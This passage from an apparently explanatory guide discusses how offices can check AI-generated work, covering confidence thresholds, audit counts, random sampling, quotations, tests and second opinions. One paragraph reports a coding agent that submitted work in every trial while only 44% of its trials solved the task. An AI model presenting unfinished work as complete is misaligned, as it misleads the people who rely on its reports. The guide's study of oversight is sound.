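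Ahuja measured how much work that leaves if at most 1% of answers may still be wrong after review. Ahuja chose the threshold on half the cases and applied it to the other half, as an office would when it moves from a pilot to new work. With the plain setup, reviewers had to check 100% of the answers because there were no confidence scores to sort by. Asking for citations and confidence scores cut this to 49% and added about two seconds to each run.

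In three of the 20 configurations tested this way, more than 1% of the answers in the second half were still wrong after review, which nobody would have noticed without the second half. The review share would also have looked better, at 40%, if Ahuja had chosen the threshold after seeing the errors.

The 49% is an average, and the individual savings probably vary widely. The stated confidence in this setup had an average detectability score of only 0.63, below Ahuja's own standard, so its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones can't explain the whole saving. Some of the saving probably comes from work like copying fields, where the first half contained no errors and the threshold could drop until almost nothing needed review. The 3/*n* rule applies there too, so a first half without errors justifies skipping the review only if it contains enough cases.

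A confidence score can be well calibrated and still not help a reviewer decide which answers to check. A score is calibrated if, of the answers given 80% confidence, about 80% are right. A model that gets 81% of its answers right and reports 81% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) reports a case close to this, in which a small model answered reading-comprehension questions and was asked for its own confidence. It gave only eight different values over 10,705 answers, and no threshold on that score gave a set of answers that was even 90% right.

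They then trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activations whether an answer was right. At a threshold where 95% of the accepted answers were right, the reviewer could skip 62% of all answers. Of the answers left for review, 43% were wrong, compared with 19% overall.

Current large models sort their own answers better than that small one did. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested them on questions about land changes in satellite images. But the models use the confidence scale very differently, as seen in the answers they gave a confidence of 0.9 or more.

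| Model | AUC | Share of answers at 0.9 or more | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.79 | 1.9% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.78 | 45.4% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.76 | 41.3% | 96.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.79 | 54.6% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.67 | 89.1% | 84.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra separate right answers from wrong ones about equally well, but a threshold of 0.9 would let a reviewer skip almost none of one model's answers and nearly half of the other's. With Gemini 3 Flash, the same threshold would let the reviewer skip many answers, 15% of which are wrong.

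Stated confidence is therefore safer to treat as a ranking than as a probability. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), leading models from six developers gave 72% of their wrong answers with a confidence of at least 80 out of 100. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had a model estimate its chance of settling each of 100 open conjectures in geometry. The probabilities were off, but the model was still more likely to settle the conjectures it rated higher, with an AUC of 0.71.

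### How many audits a threshold needs

Testing a threshold on a second sample shows roughly how well it works. An office that wants a guarantee needs more audits, and *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) works out how many. In its case study, one model answered questions about financial reports while a stronger model scored each answer from 0 to 1 and gave feedback. The first model could revise its answer for up to ten rounds. The office wanted at most 5% of the answers it released without human review to be wrong.

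When answers were released based on high scores alone, requiring five scores in a row of at least 0.95 automated 77% of the questions, but 5.7% of the released answers were wrong. Requiring three perfect scores in a row eliminated the errors but automated only 1.3% of the questions.

Cho and Sun instead audit a sample of answers and use the results to test 30 release rules, each combining one of three score thresholds with a limit of one to ten rounds. They approve a rule only if its audited answers contain so few errors that a true error rate of 5% or more is implausible. They then use the approved rule that releases the most answers. The procedure has at most a 10% chance of choosing a rule with a true error rate of 5% or more. In the case study, they used a corrected answer key in place of human experts.

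The rule they usually ended up with releases the first answer to get a perfect score within ten rounds. On new questions, it automated 25% of the work, and 1.2% of the answers it released were wrong. But with 1,000 audits, the procedure approved this rule in 3 of 30 repetitions and sent everything to people in the other 27. With 5,000 audits, it approved the rule in 29 of 30.

Those numbers are much larger than the 59 clean audits that would certify a 5% limit for a single rule, partly because of the selection trap. Choosing the best of 30 rules on the same data creates 30 chances for a rule to look good by luck, so each rule needs stronger evidence. Most of the audits also fell on answers with less than perfect scores, which provide no evidence about the strict rule. An office can avoid much of this extra auditing by picking one strict threshold from a small pilot and then auditing only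 new answers above it.

The number of audits needed depends even more on the gap between the AI's true error rate and the office's limit. Halving this gap roughly quadruples the number. In Cho and Sun's simulations, 600 audits were enough when the error rate was five percentage points below the limit, but 16,300 were needed when the gap was one point. On a set of harder questions, the perfect-score rule was wrong only 1.5% of the time, yet 800 audits were never enough to approve it for a 5% limit. They were enough for a 10% limit in 22 of 30 repetitions.

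### Relaxing the checks and restoring them

Factory inspectors have long had procedures for checking less without stopping. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes one that H. F. Dodge introduced for production lines. The inspector examines every item until a set number in a row are free of defects, then examines only a fraction, and goes back to examining every item after finding a defect.

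The US rules for agricultural inspection, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Title 7*, relax the checks in steps. After ten acceptable lots in a row, inspectors check half the lots, and after ten more they check a quarter. If one lot is bad, they go back to checking every lot. They must choose the lots at random, for example by tossing a coin, and may not take every other lot. An office should also choose at random, because work often follows a regular pattern. If every fourth brief covers the same three companies, checking only those briefs would miss problems in the briefs on other companies.

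The steps suit AI work better than the number ten does, because inspectors judge whole lots of goods, while ten clean briefs are only ten outputs. After ten clean briefs, the AI could still plausibly have an error rate of up to 26%. The office should use the 3/*n* rule to choose the length of the clean run based on the error rate it can accept.

The size of the continuing audit depends on how many errors the office is willing to let through before it notices a problem. Suppose it audits a random fraction *f* of the outputs, and the audit catches every error it meets. Each flawed output then has a chance *f* of landing in the audit, so on average

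1/*f* − 1 flawed outputs

go out before the first one is caught. An office that audits one brief in ten lets nine flawed briefs through on average, and one that audits a quarter lets three through. This holds whether the AI has become slightly worse or much worse, although a worse AI gets through the nine sooner. With bad luck it takes longer. At one in ten, the office needs 29 flawed briefs before it has a 95% chance of having caught one.

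An office with a lot of work can instead choose a number of audits for each period. Showing every quarter that the error rate is still below 2% takes about 150 audits with no errors. That is 5% of 3,000 outputs but only 0.5% of 30,000, so a continuing audit takes relatively little effort for large volumes of similar work. If the AI has a steady error rate of 1%, though, 150 audits will usually find at least one error. Allowing one error takes about 240 audits for the same 2% limit, and the office should decide whether to allow it before the quarter begins.

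When the office sorts answers by confidence, the audit has to include answers above the threshold. Otherwise the records cover only the answers the AI was unsure about, and the office would miss a growing number of confident mistakes. For this reason, Alves and Vermeersch recommend that people keep reviewing a fraction of the confident answers.

Some changes should bring back full checking before any error turns up. *MIL-STD-1916*, a US military standard for inspection, ends sampling when production stops for more than three operating days or when the product or the conditions of production change. The agricultural rules permit reduced inspection only where all lots "can be expected to be of essentially the same quality", as eCFR's *§ 42.120 Description and qualification* puts it. For AI work, three kinds of change break that condition:

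- **A new model version.** In *EarthRecord*, the step from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol raised the share of answers at 0.9 confidence or more from 41% to 55%. The newer version was also slightly more accurate there, but the office can't know that in advance.
- **A new kind of input.** When Alves and Vermeersch moved their trained score to six other sets of questions, the accuracy of the answers above a fixed threshold fell from 95% to 88%. Even with a new threshold chosen for the new questions, reviewers could skip only 21% of the answers at 95% accuracy, down from 62%.
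- **Changed instructions.** Cho and Sun's guarantee requires both models and the way they run to stay the same from the audit onwards. A new prompt may improve the work, but it produces drafts that the old audits didn't sample.

After such a change, the count of clean audits restarts from zero. An office that writes three briefs a week needs more than two years to collect 352 of them, and it will almost certainly change models before then. It therefore can't collect enough clean audits to justify skipping the check on a task with those stakes, and can save time only by making each check quicker.

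## Making your own check quick

How long a check takes depends partly on what the checker knows or has available. A checker can find a wrong figure quickly if they already know the right one, or if they have a page reference, a test to run, a list of changes or a total that must match. In Lijo's model, checkers also miss fewer errors with such aids, but each aid exposes only some kinds of error.

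### When the checker knows the answer

Reporters at Bergens Tidende, a Norwegian regional daily, publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day. The paper doesn't let AI write these, but a model writes a short version of each finished story. The reporter checks the short version, then an editor does. The paper's development editor told Trattner (2026, *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*) that the reporter's check takes between a few seconds and two minutes. Writing the short version by hand would take three to five minutes.

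The editor estimated these times rather than measuring them. Trattner also discloses that Bergens Tidende and its owner, Schibsted Media, help fund the research centre he directs. If the estimates are right, reporters save between one and nearly five minutes per story, or 15 to 100 minutes a day across the newsroom. The editor's check adds a minute or two. If the editor wouldn't have checked a version written by the reporter, slow checks by both of them could take longer than writing it.

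The same editor guesses that about one summary in ten needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or the summary misses what the reporter considers the main point. A stranger could find every sentence of a summary that misses the main point in the story, but the reporter notices what is missing. The reporter is less likely to notice an error that was already in the story, such as the wrong age for the mayor, because the summary repeats what the reporter wrote.

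The one-in-ten figure includes only problems that somebody noticed. The paper knows of no critical mistakes published this way, but some may also have gone unnoticed. The editor wrote that the summaries "almost never" contain hallucinations (invented content), while a colleague at Schibsted Media called hallucinations "surprisingly common" in AI-generated content generally. Trattner suggests that a narrow task may produce fewer errors and that people who know the material may spot the remaining ones faster, but he can't separate the two explanations.

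VG, Norway's largest newspaper, filters AI work before a journalist looks at it. A model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of about 200 new articles a day, and a second model checks the suggestions. In October 2026 the second model rejected about one attempt in six across all the newsrooms that use the system, though this rate doesn't show how many of the rejected attempts were actually bad. A journalist checks the suggestions that pass, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

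Quotations need a separate check, even by someone who knows the material. Fjell-Ljom, a small Norwegian paper, asked a model to summarise the minutes of a meeting. Several times the summary contained quotations, though the minutes had none. Their content wasn't exactly wrong, but nobody had said the words, according to *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* (Lillegjære and Vold, 2026). At a Cleveland newsroom where reporters check articles that AI writes from their material, staff told Columbia Journalism Review that AI is most likely to get quotations wrong. A reader who checks only the gist will miss an invented quotation, but can find it in seconds by searching the source for the quoted words.

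### When someone else has to check

People checking work they didn't do must first find out what a right answer would look like. In 2025 the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 US desk workers about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but doesn't advance the task. According to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 40% had received some in the previous month, and each case took them 1 hour 56 minutes on average to deal with.

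Most of that time would have been needed without AI too. In AB magazine's *Stop the workslop*, a BetterUp researcher says that dealing with workslop takes about 20 minutes longer than if the sender hadn't used AI. If AI saved the sender half an hour, the sender and recipient together would still save about ten minutes, not counting the effects of any errors that neither of them caught.

Workday (2026), a software company that sells AI products, reports a survey of 3,200 employees who use AI at large organisations. They spent nearly 40% of the time they saved on rework, which includes checking, correcting and rewriting outputs. Some of that time was presumably well spent. The figure doesn't separate people checking their own AI drafts from people checking a colleague's, so it can't be used to measure how much harder it is to check a colleague's. Both surveys rely on people's own estimates,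 and neither covers anything as short as a newsroom summary.

Some senders openly leave the checking to the recipient. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, a 2026 survey of office workers, 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI work that the recipient had to verify, shorten or redo. One objected to colleagues who attach a note asking the reader to verify the content: "it's as if they're subcontracting the work to ME!"

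Leaving a check to your readers also means that each of them has to repeat it. Ma (2026) points out in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that each reader who wants to judge a scientific paper's claims has to find the evidence for them and work out the unstated assumptions. Ma proposes that authors record how the claims connect to their evidence and assumptions once, in a structured companion to the paper. The same reasoning applies to the nine-figure brief. If three readers each spend two minutes looking up each figure, they spend 54 minutes in total. Page references from the analyst that cut each look-up to 30 seconds would reduce the total to about 14 minutes.

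### Explanations that people can check

Most experiments found that people caught no more of an AI's errors when it explained its answers, though researchers had hoped they would. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that checking the explanations took as much effort as doing the tasks. They ran five experiments in which 731 people worked on mazes, mostly choosing the true exit from four candidates. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path, either highlighted on the maze or written as a list of steps ("left, up, right"). Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

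Highlighting the AI's path through a maze reduced overreliance only in the hardest mazes (50 by 50 squares). In the easiest mazes, checking the path was about as easy as solving the maze. Written steps didn't help at any size because following them was as complex as solving the maze alone, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023).

In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. With so few people, up to 18% of users could still accept one, according to the formula for clean audits. This version also needed software that could recognise an illegal path, which could reject the answer automatically.

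*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation helps people make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments, including the mazes. In five, the explanation allowed verification, and each time the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24 it didn't, and the pair did better than either alone in only three. In those three, the pair also did so when the person saw only the AI's answer and confidence, without an explanation. The pattern supports their argument, but they already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification.

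An explanation can also prove less than the checker needs. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that has to name the nearest of a maze's three exits. A path to the exit it names proves that the exit can be reached, but the person can't tell whether that exit is the nearest without the shortest paths to the other two. Similarly, a reference to a filing can prove that a company reported revenue of $4.2 billion, but not whether the company has since corrected the figure.

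### References and quotations

Most AI citation systems put a reference directly after the claim. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) found this style in 62% of the studies it reviewed. The reader then knows which document to open but may still have to search it for the supporting passage.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US users of AI chatbots for *When Should I Trust This?* and found that about 95% checked answers some of the time, but only 14 people always did. In separate interviews, people preferred to see the relevant passage quoted because it saved them effort. The researchers then showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer with a confidence rating, source labels, both or neither. These indicators had a small effect on first impressions, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. The experiment measured what people thought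 of the chatbot, so it can't show whether the designs help people catch errors.

*Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) surveyed 203 peer reviewers, and 178 named time as an obstacle to checking citations. The reviewers mainly wanted help finding and judging the evidence, rather than a tool that would do the whole check.

A quotation provides that help only if it supports the whole claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 questions using medical guidelines and back every claim with a word-for-word quotation. A program checked whether each quotation was in the guideline, and an AI model judged whether it supported the whole claim. The last column of the table shows the results after the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations.

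| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims fully supported by it | Fully supported after a further search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Most of the claims that Claude Opus 5 failed to back up were not invented. Its quotations usually supported part of the claim, and the guideline often contained support for the rest. But a reader who sees a genuine quotation may assume it proves the whole sentence. In the brief, "revenue of $4.2 billion" could be quoted exactly and still not show which period the number covers, unless the quotation includes the column heading. The test didn't include newer models such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, which may quote better.

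Software can do some of the matching. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026) describes SCILIRE, a system that turns scientific papers into tables of data. SCILIRE looks for each extracted value in the source, shows how closely it matches, and can bring up the three passages most likely to support it. A similar tool would usually catch a number in the brief that came from another company, because that number isn't in the right filing. It would miss a year-to-date total taken from the wrong column, because that number is in the filing. It could also miss swapped digits if it accepts approximate matches.

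An operating margin may not appear in the filing, so its reference has to give the operating income, the revenue and the division. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes a chatbot that similarly cites the steps of the analysis behind each claim about a dataset.

References don't show what a brief leaves out. Suppose a brief reports that a company's net income doubled but doesn't mention that this was because it sold a factory. The figure and its reference are both correct, but the reader gets the wrong idea of how the business is doing.

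### Tests, totals and lists of changes

For some work, such as computer code, the checker can run a test instead of looking for a source. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reports a comparison of four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every trial, but an outside check found that only 44% of its trials solved the task. A test catches failures only in the behaviour it covers. If the AI wrote both the program and the test, both may contain the same misunderstanding of the request.

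Checking figures against a known total takes almost no setup. If revenue for the first and second quarters doesn't add up to the six-month figure, at least one of the three numbers is wrong. A difference divisible by nine suggests swapped digits, because swapping two digits changes a number by a multiple of nine (52 − 25 = 27). Checking totals can reveal missing and mistyped amounts, but not errors that cancel out or an amount under the wrong heading.

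A list of changes helps when the checker has already approved an earlier version. Suppose the analyst has checked all nine figures and asks the model to correct two. Comparing the drafts shows whether the other seven are unchanged, so the analyst needn't look them up again. The comparison catches changes nobody asked for, but it draws attention away from text that should have changed and didn't. If the corrected margin is lower than last quarter's, the draft may still refer to "rising margins". Jarmak warns that a reviewer with a short list of code changes and passing tests may not have seen the riskiest decisions.

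Work can pass all these checks even when the AI has answered the wrong question. For example, a brief might have nine correct figures, good references and matching totals, but cover the second quarter when the client needed the third.

### A quick check of the nine-figure brief

The analyst can prepare for the check by asking for a table that has one row per company and gives the page, row label and column heading beside each figure. A missing figure then leaves an empty cell.

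Revenue, operating income and net income are normally all on a company's income statement, so it makes sense to check one company at a time. If the first figure for each company takes two minutes, including finding the right column, and the other two take half a minute each, the full check takes 9 minutes instead of 18. With Lijo's costs, the check is then worthwhile whenever more than about 1.5% of briefs contain an error, down from 3.1%.

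When less is at stake, the analyst can check one company and use the result to decide whether to continue. This works because errors often share a cause. A model that took one figure from the year-to-date column may well have taken others from it.

Suppose that in one brief out of ten, each figure has a 30% chance of being wrong, and that in the rest the chance is 0.5%. About 14% of briefs then contain an error. If catching the errors in a flawed brief saves an hour, checking all nine figures takes 9 minutes and saves only about 8 on average. Checking one company first, and the other two only if it has an error, takes about 3.5 minutes on average and saves 4.7. The chance of an error in the other six figures is only 6% if the first company's figures are all correct, but 74% if one is wrong, which makes the remaining 6 minutes of checking worthwhile.

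The whole check then goes as follows:

1. Compare the brief's heading, companies and period with the original request.
2. Compare the figures with last quarter's brief. Second-quarter revenue close to twice the first quarter's is probably a six-month total, and an unchanged figure is probably an old one. Look also for the same number under two companies.
3. Start with the company whose figures look oddest, or pick one at random if none do. The AI's stated confidence can guide the choice if an audit has shown that it is informative. Read each figure in the filing before looking back at the draft, and recalculate the margin.
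4. If all three figures are right, stop only if an error elsewhere in the brief would do little harm. For a brief that goes to a client, check all nine.
5. If any figure is wrong, or a reference doesn't lead to the number, check all nine whatever the stakes.
6. After a repair, compare the old and new drafts, look up every figure that changed and reread the sentences that mention it.

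## Asking a colleague for a second opinion

If the analyst has misread the client's request, rechecking the figures won't help much, because the analyst will do it with the same misreading in mind. A colleague who reads the request afresh may spot the problem in seconds. But the colleague's time is as valuable as the analyst's, and asking them achieves little if the two tend to miss the same errors.

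### When both people miss the error

Suppose the analyst misses a share *m*₁ of flawed outputs and the colleague misses a share *m*₂. If their misses are independent, both of them miss *m*₁*m*₂. When the misses overlap, the share is larger:

share missed by both = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two people's misses. The formula comes from scoring each person 1 for every flawed output they miss and 0 for every one they catch. The share that both miss is the average of the product of their scores. That average equals the product of their separate averages plus the covariance, which is ρ times the product of the two standard deviations, each equal to √(*m*(1 − *m*)).

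If each person misses 40% of flawed outputs, the results are as follows.

| Correlation | Missed by both | Analyst's misses that the colleague catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 22% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 30% |
| 1 | 40% | none |

An office that tests the colleague alone will measure a 60% detection rate in every row, but how much the colleague adds to the analyst's check depends on the figure in the last column.

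The difference can determine whether asking is worthwhile. In the earlier example, 10% of drafts contain an error and catching one saves 590 minutes. If the colleague's misses are independent of the analyst's, the colleague prevents an escaped error in 2.4% of briefs, which saves an average of 14 minutes per brief. If the correlation is 0.5, the saving is 7 minutes. A ten-minute review by the colleague is therefore worthwhile only in the first case.

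These savings assume that the analyst's own check was fairly weak. After the 12.3 minutes of checking that Lijo's formula recommends, only 0.85% of briefs still contain an error, and a colleague who catches 60% of those saves three minutes per brief. Higher stakes don't raise that figure, because the analyst then checks for longer. In Lijo's model, a colleague who would search the draft in the same way and at the same speed is therefore never worth interrupting. The colleague has to find the remaining errors faster than the analyst would, or find some that the analyst never would.

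People with the same training often miss the same things. Suppose half the errors in a firm's briefs are wrong figures and half are misleading sentences, and two accountants each miss 10% of the wrong figures and 70% of the misleading sentences. Each misses 40% of the errors overall. Even if they never speak to each other, they both miss the same 25% of the errors, because misleading sentences are hard for both of them. If one accountant is replaced by an editor who misses 70% of the wrong figures and 10% of the misleading sentences, the share that both people miss falls to 7%, although the editor also misses 40% overall. The correlation between the two people's misses is 0.375 for the two accountants and −0.375 for the accountant and the editor.

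Seeing the AI's answer first has a similar effect, because both people may anchor on the same wrong figure. People also make some of the same mistakes as AI models (measured in the next section), and they are unlikely to notice a mistake in a draft if they would have made it themselves.

Each person may also check less carefully because they trust the other to have looked. If that raises each person's miss rate from 40% to 60%, together they miss 36% of errors even if their misses are independent. One person who felt solely responsible would have missed 40%, so adding the second person barely helps. If the colleague approves whatever the analyst has approved, the colleague catches none of the errors the analyst missed.

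### Crews, nurses and radiologists

Industries have paired people up for decades to reduce human error, with mixed results. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) had people work through a simulated flight, alone or in crews of two, with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Crews were as likely as individuals to miss problems the aid hadn't flagged and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed unflagged problems. Both crew members were watching the same aid, so its failures could mislead them both.

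Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a dose before a patient receives it. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed nurses giving more than 5,000 doses at a children's hospital. Where the rules required a second check, only about 1% of doses got an independent one. In more than 90%, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the result of a calculation. The required checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors.

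Errors were less common when the check was optional and the nurses chose to do one. The check may not explain the whole difference, because nurses who volunteer for one may be more careful in other ways. But people who ask for a check because something worries them also have a reason to look closely, which they don't have when the signature is routine.

In *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography*, Taylor and Potts (2008) combined the results of earlier breast screening studies and found that two readers detected more cancers than one. When the screening programme settled disagreements by arbitration, it also called back fewer women for further tests.

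Second readers raise false alarms too, so it matters how a programme settles disagreements. If two readers each wrongly flag 10% of healthy scans, independently of each other, a programme that calls back everyone flagged by either reader will call back 19% of healthy women. Similarly, an office that sends back every draft anyone objects to will send back more correct drafts than if only one person checked them.

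### How people use a second opinion

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested how a second opinion affects someone who already has an AI's answer. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI suggested an answer for each review and was right on 15 of the 20. It was a version of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, which the researchers deliberately left inaccurate so that they could see how people reacted to its mistakes.

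The second opinions came from 34 other workers who had judged the same reviews without seeing the AI's answers. Lu and colleagues picked the three who agreed with the AI most often, three who agreed about half the time, and the three who agreed least. In the first experiment, with 428 participants, one group saw only the AI's answer. Each of the other groups also saw one opinion per review, all drawn from one of these three sets of workers.

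All three sets of opinions reduced overreliance (accepting the AI's wrong answers) and increased underreliance (rejecting its right ones). When the opinions came from the workers who agreed most often, participants accepted about 12 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers but rejected about 6 points more of the right ones. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the first change raised accuracy by 3 points and the second lowered it by 4.6. Lu and colleagues found no significant change in overall accuracy.

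The same arithmetic suggests that always showing a second opinion helps only when the AI is fairly inaccurate. If the two shifts stayed the same size, they would cancel out for an AI that is right 66% of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, participants would lose about 5 points of accuracy. The shifts would probably change with a better AI, but Lu and colleagues also expect that always showing a second opinion would do more harm as the AI's accuracy rises.

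The quality of the opinions explains much of this result. Lu and colleagues report how often each group of workers agreed with the AI when it was right and when it was wrong. The other figures in this table follow from those rates.

| Workers giving the opinion | Agreed with AI | Were right | AI wrong when they disagreed | AI wrong when they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 77% | 72% | 43% | 20% |
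| Medium agreement | 50% | 52% | 27% | 23% |
| Low agreement | 30% | 42% | 26% | 22% |

The AI was wrong on 25% of the reviews, so an objection from the medium or low group gave almost no indication of whether the AI had made a mistake. An objection from the high group was a useful warning, but the AI was still right in 57% of those cases. A participant who always followed the AI would have got 75% right, while one who switched at every objection from the high group would have got 72%, so an objection was at best a reason to read the review again.

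Participants seem to have treated objections as votes. An objection made them less likely to follow the AI whether or not the AI was right, and objections from the least reliable workers had about as much effect as those from the most reliable. Agreement didn't make participants more likely to follow the AI.

The second experiment, with 516 people, used the same opinions but told some participants that the opinions came from another AI. The label made no significant difference to how people used them. Accuracy fell significantly in two of the four groups that saw opinions, the one shown high-agreement opinions labelled as AI and the one shown low-agreement opinions labelled as human. These results don't identify a particular label or set of workers as the cause, but they also don't support the idea that more advice is at least harmless.

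### Asking only when in doubt

The third experiment had 336 participants and showed a second opinion only when someone clicked a button. Among everyone who had the button, underreliance still rose, and neither overreliance nor accuracy changed significantly. Most people never clicked it. In the group with high-agreement opinions, 31 people, about a third, clicked at least once.

Lu and colleagues then compared those 31 with similar people who had no button, matching them on age, education and other traits. The 31 accepted 47% of the AI's wrong answers, while their matches accepted 61%, and they didn't reject significantly more of its right ones. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for their matches, a difference that could be due to chance. The 44 people who requested low-agreement opinions also relied less on the AI's wrong answers, but they rejected more of its right ones.

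This is promising but weak evidence for letting people choose when to ask. The researchers looked at these subgroups after the main comparison had shown no benefit, and 31 pairs is a small sample. Matching also can't remove differences that nobody measured. Someone who clicks the button may be more willing to doubt an AI, and would have caught more errors even without the second opinion.

The participants weren't very good at knowing when to ask, either. In the high-agreement group, those who used the button clicked it on 51% of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right. Good timing therefore explains little of any benefit from asking. A bigger reason may be that these opinions agreed with the AI on most of the reviews it got right, so they rarely led anyone to abandon a correct answer.

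The results of all three experiments apply more to quick labelling work than to careful checking. Each review was at least 280 words long, and the median participant in the first experiment finished all 20 in 176 seconds. Nobody reads 5,600 words that fast, so many participants must have skimmed the reviews or just compared the suggestions. The task required no expertise but wasn't easy, since the workers in the pilot got only 64% right on their own. Participants also saw only a stranger's verdict, without a reason, whereas a colleague can point the analyst to a column in a filing to check.

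### Choosing whom to ask

Some colleagues are more likely than others to judge a case differently from the AI. *Doubting AI Predictions* (De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski, 2022) describes two ways to identify them from their past judgements. The methods are best suited to AI that has learned from experts' decisions, as in some medical imaging, because such a model usually combines the experts' judgements into a single answer and hides their disagreements.

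The simpler method trains a separate model for each colleague to predict their judgement. When the AI answers yes or no to a new case, the person asks the colleague predicted to be least likely to give the same answer. This works only if enough of each colleague's past decisions are on record to train the models.

The other method uses one model trained on everyone's decisions, and measures how its answer would shift if one colleague's decisions had counted slightly more. It gives each of that colleague's past cases a weight of 1 + ε in training, while everyone else's keep a weight of 1. The colleague's influence on a new case *x* is then

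influence = ∂P(yes | *x*)/∂ε, at ε = 0.

If the AI answers yes, the person asks the colleague with the most negative influence, whose past decisions shift the model most towards no. If nobody's influence is negative, no colleague is likely to object, so the person doesn't need to interrupt anyone.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested both methods on the judgements of six physicians, who had each assessed the quality of 98 images from cervical examinations. The physicians disagreed about roughly two thirds of the images. For those images, the influence method picked someone who disagreed with the AI 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the separate models. Its advantage was larger when the AI's answer was no, at 69% compared with 50%. It also spread the requests more evenly across the physicians, so no single physician would have to answer most of them.

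The methods predict only who will disagree, though, not who will be right. In the film-review experiments, the workers who most often disagreed with the AI were right only 42% of the time, yet choosing people for disagreement alone would have favoured them. De-Arteaga and colleagues also did not have decision-makers use the recommendations, so it is still unknown whether this kind of disagreement improves decisions.

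An office usually wants the colleague who catches the most errors that the analyst misses, and this may not be the colleague who misses the fewest errors overall. Suppose the analyst misses 40% of errors. One colleague misses 30%, but those misses have a correlation of 0.6 with the analyst's because the two trained together. Another colleague misses 45%, independently of the analyst. The analyst and the first colleague would together let 25% of errors through, compared with only 18% for the analyst and the second colleague.

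Offices can use audits and seeded errors to measure how many of the analyst's misses each colleague catches, but small offices will learn this slowly. If a colleague catches 12 of 20 errors that the analyst missed, the true share could plausibly be between 36% and 81%. Until an office has better records, choosing a colleague by their job is more practical. Someone who knows the client can catch a misread request, while another analyst who uses the same model and prompt all day is more likely to miss the same errors as the first.

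A colleague's attitude to AI may also matter. *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, a training module about checking AI verdicts, cites an experiment by Beck and colleagues in which people who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors. Attitudes towards AI predicted missed errors better than any demographic trait did. A sceptic might also reject more correct work, which is another reason to ask for evidence with any objection.

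### Telling the colleague that an AI did the work

Reviewers may correct the same mistake differently depending on who they think made it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this on 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were correct. The proposed grade was too harsh for exercises with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and too lenient for those with one, which deserved a 2. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed grade to a colleague or an algorithm, then asked the teachers for their own grade.

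| Proposed grade of 5 | Fair grade | Average distance from fair grade, "colleague" | Average distance from fair grade, "algorithm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected the harsh grade less when they thought an algorithm had given it. Goulas and colleagues estimate the difference at 22% after adjusting for the teachers' background and location. The unadjusted averages in the table differ by about 14%. The difference for the lenient grade was not significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a difference as large as the one for the harsh grade.

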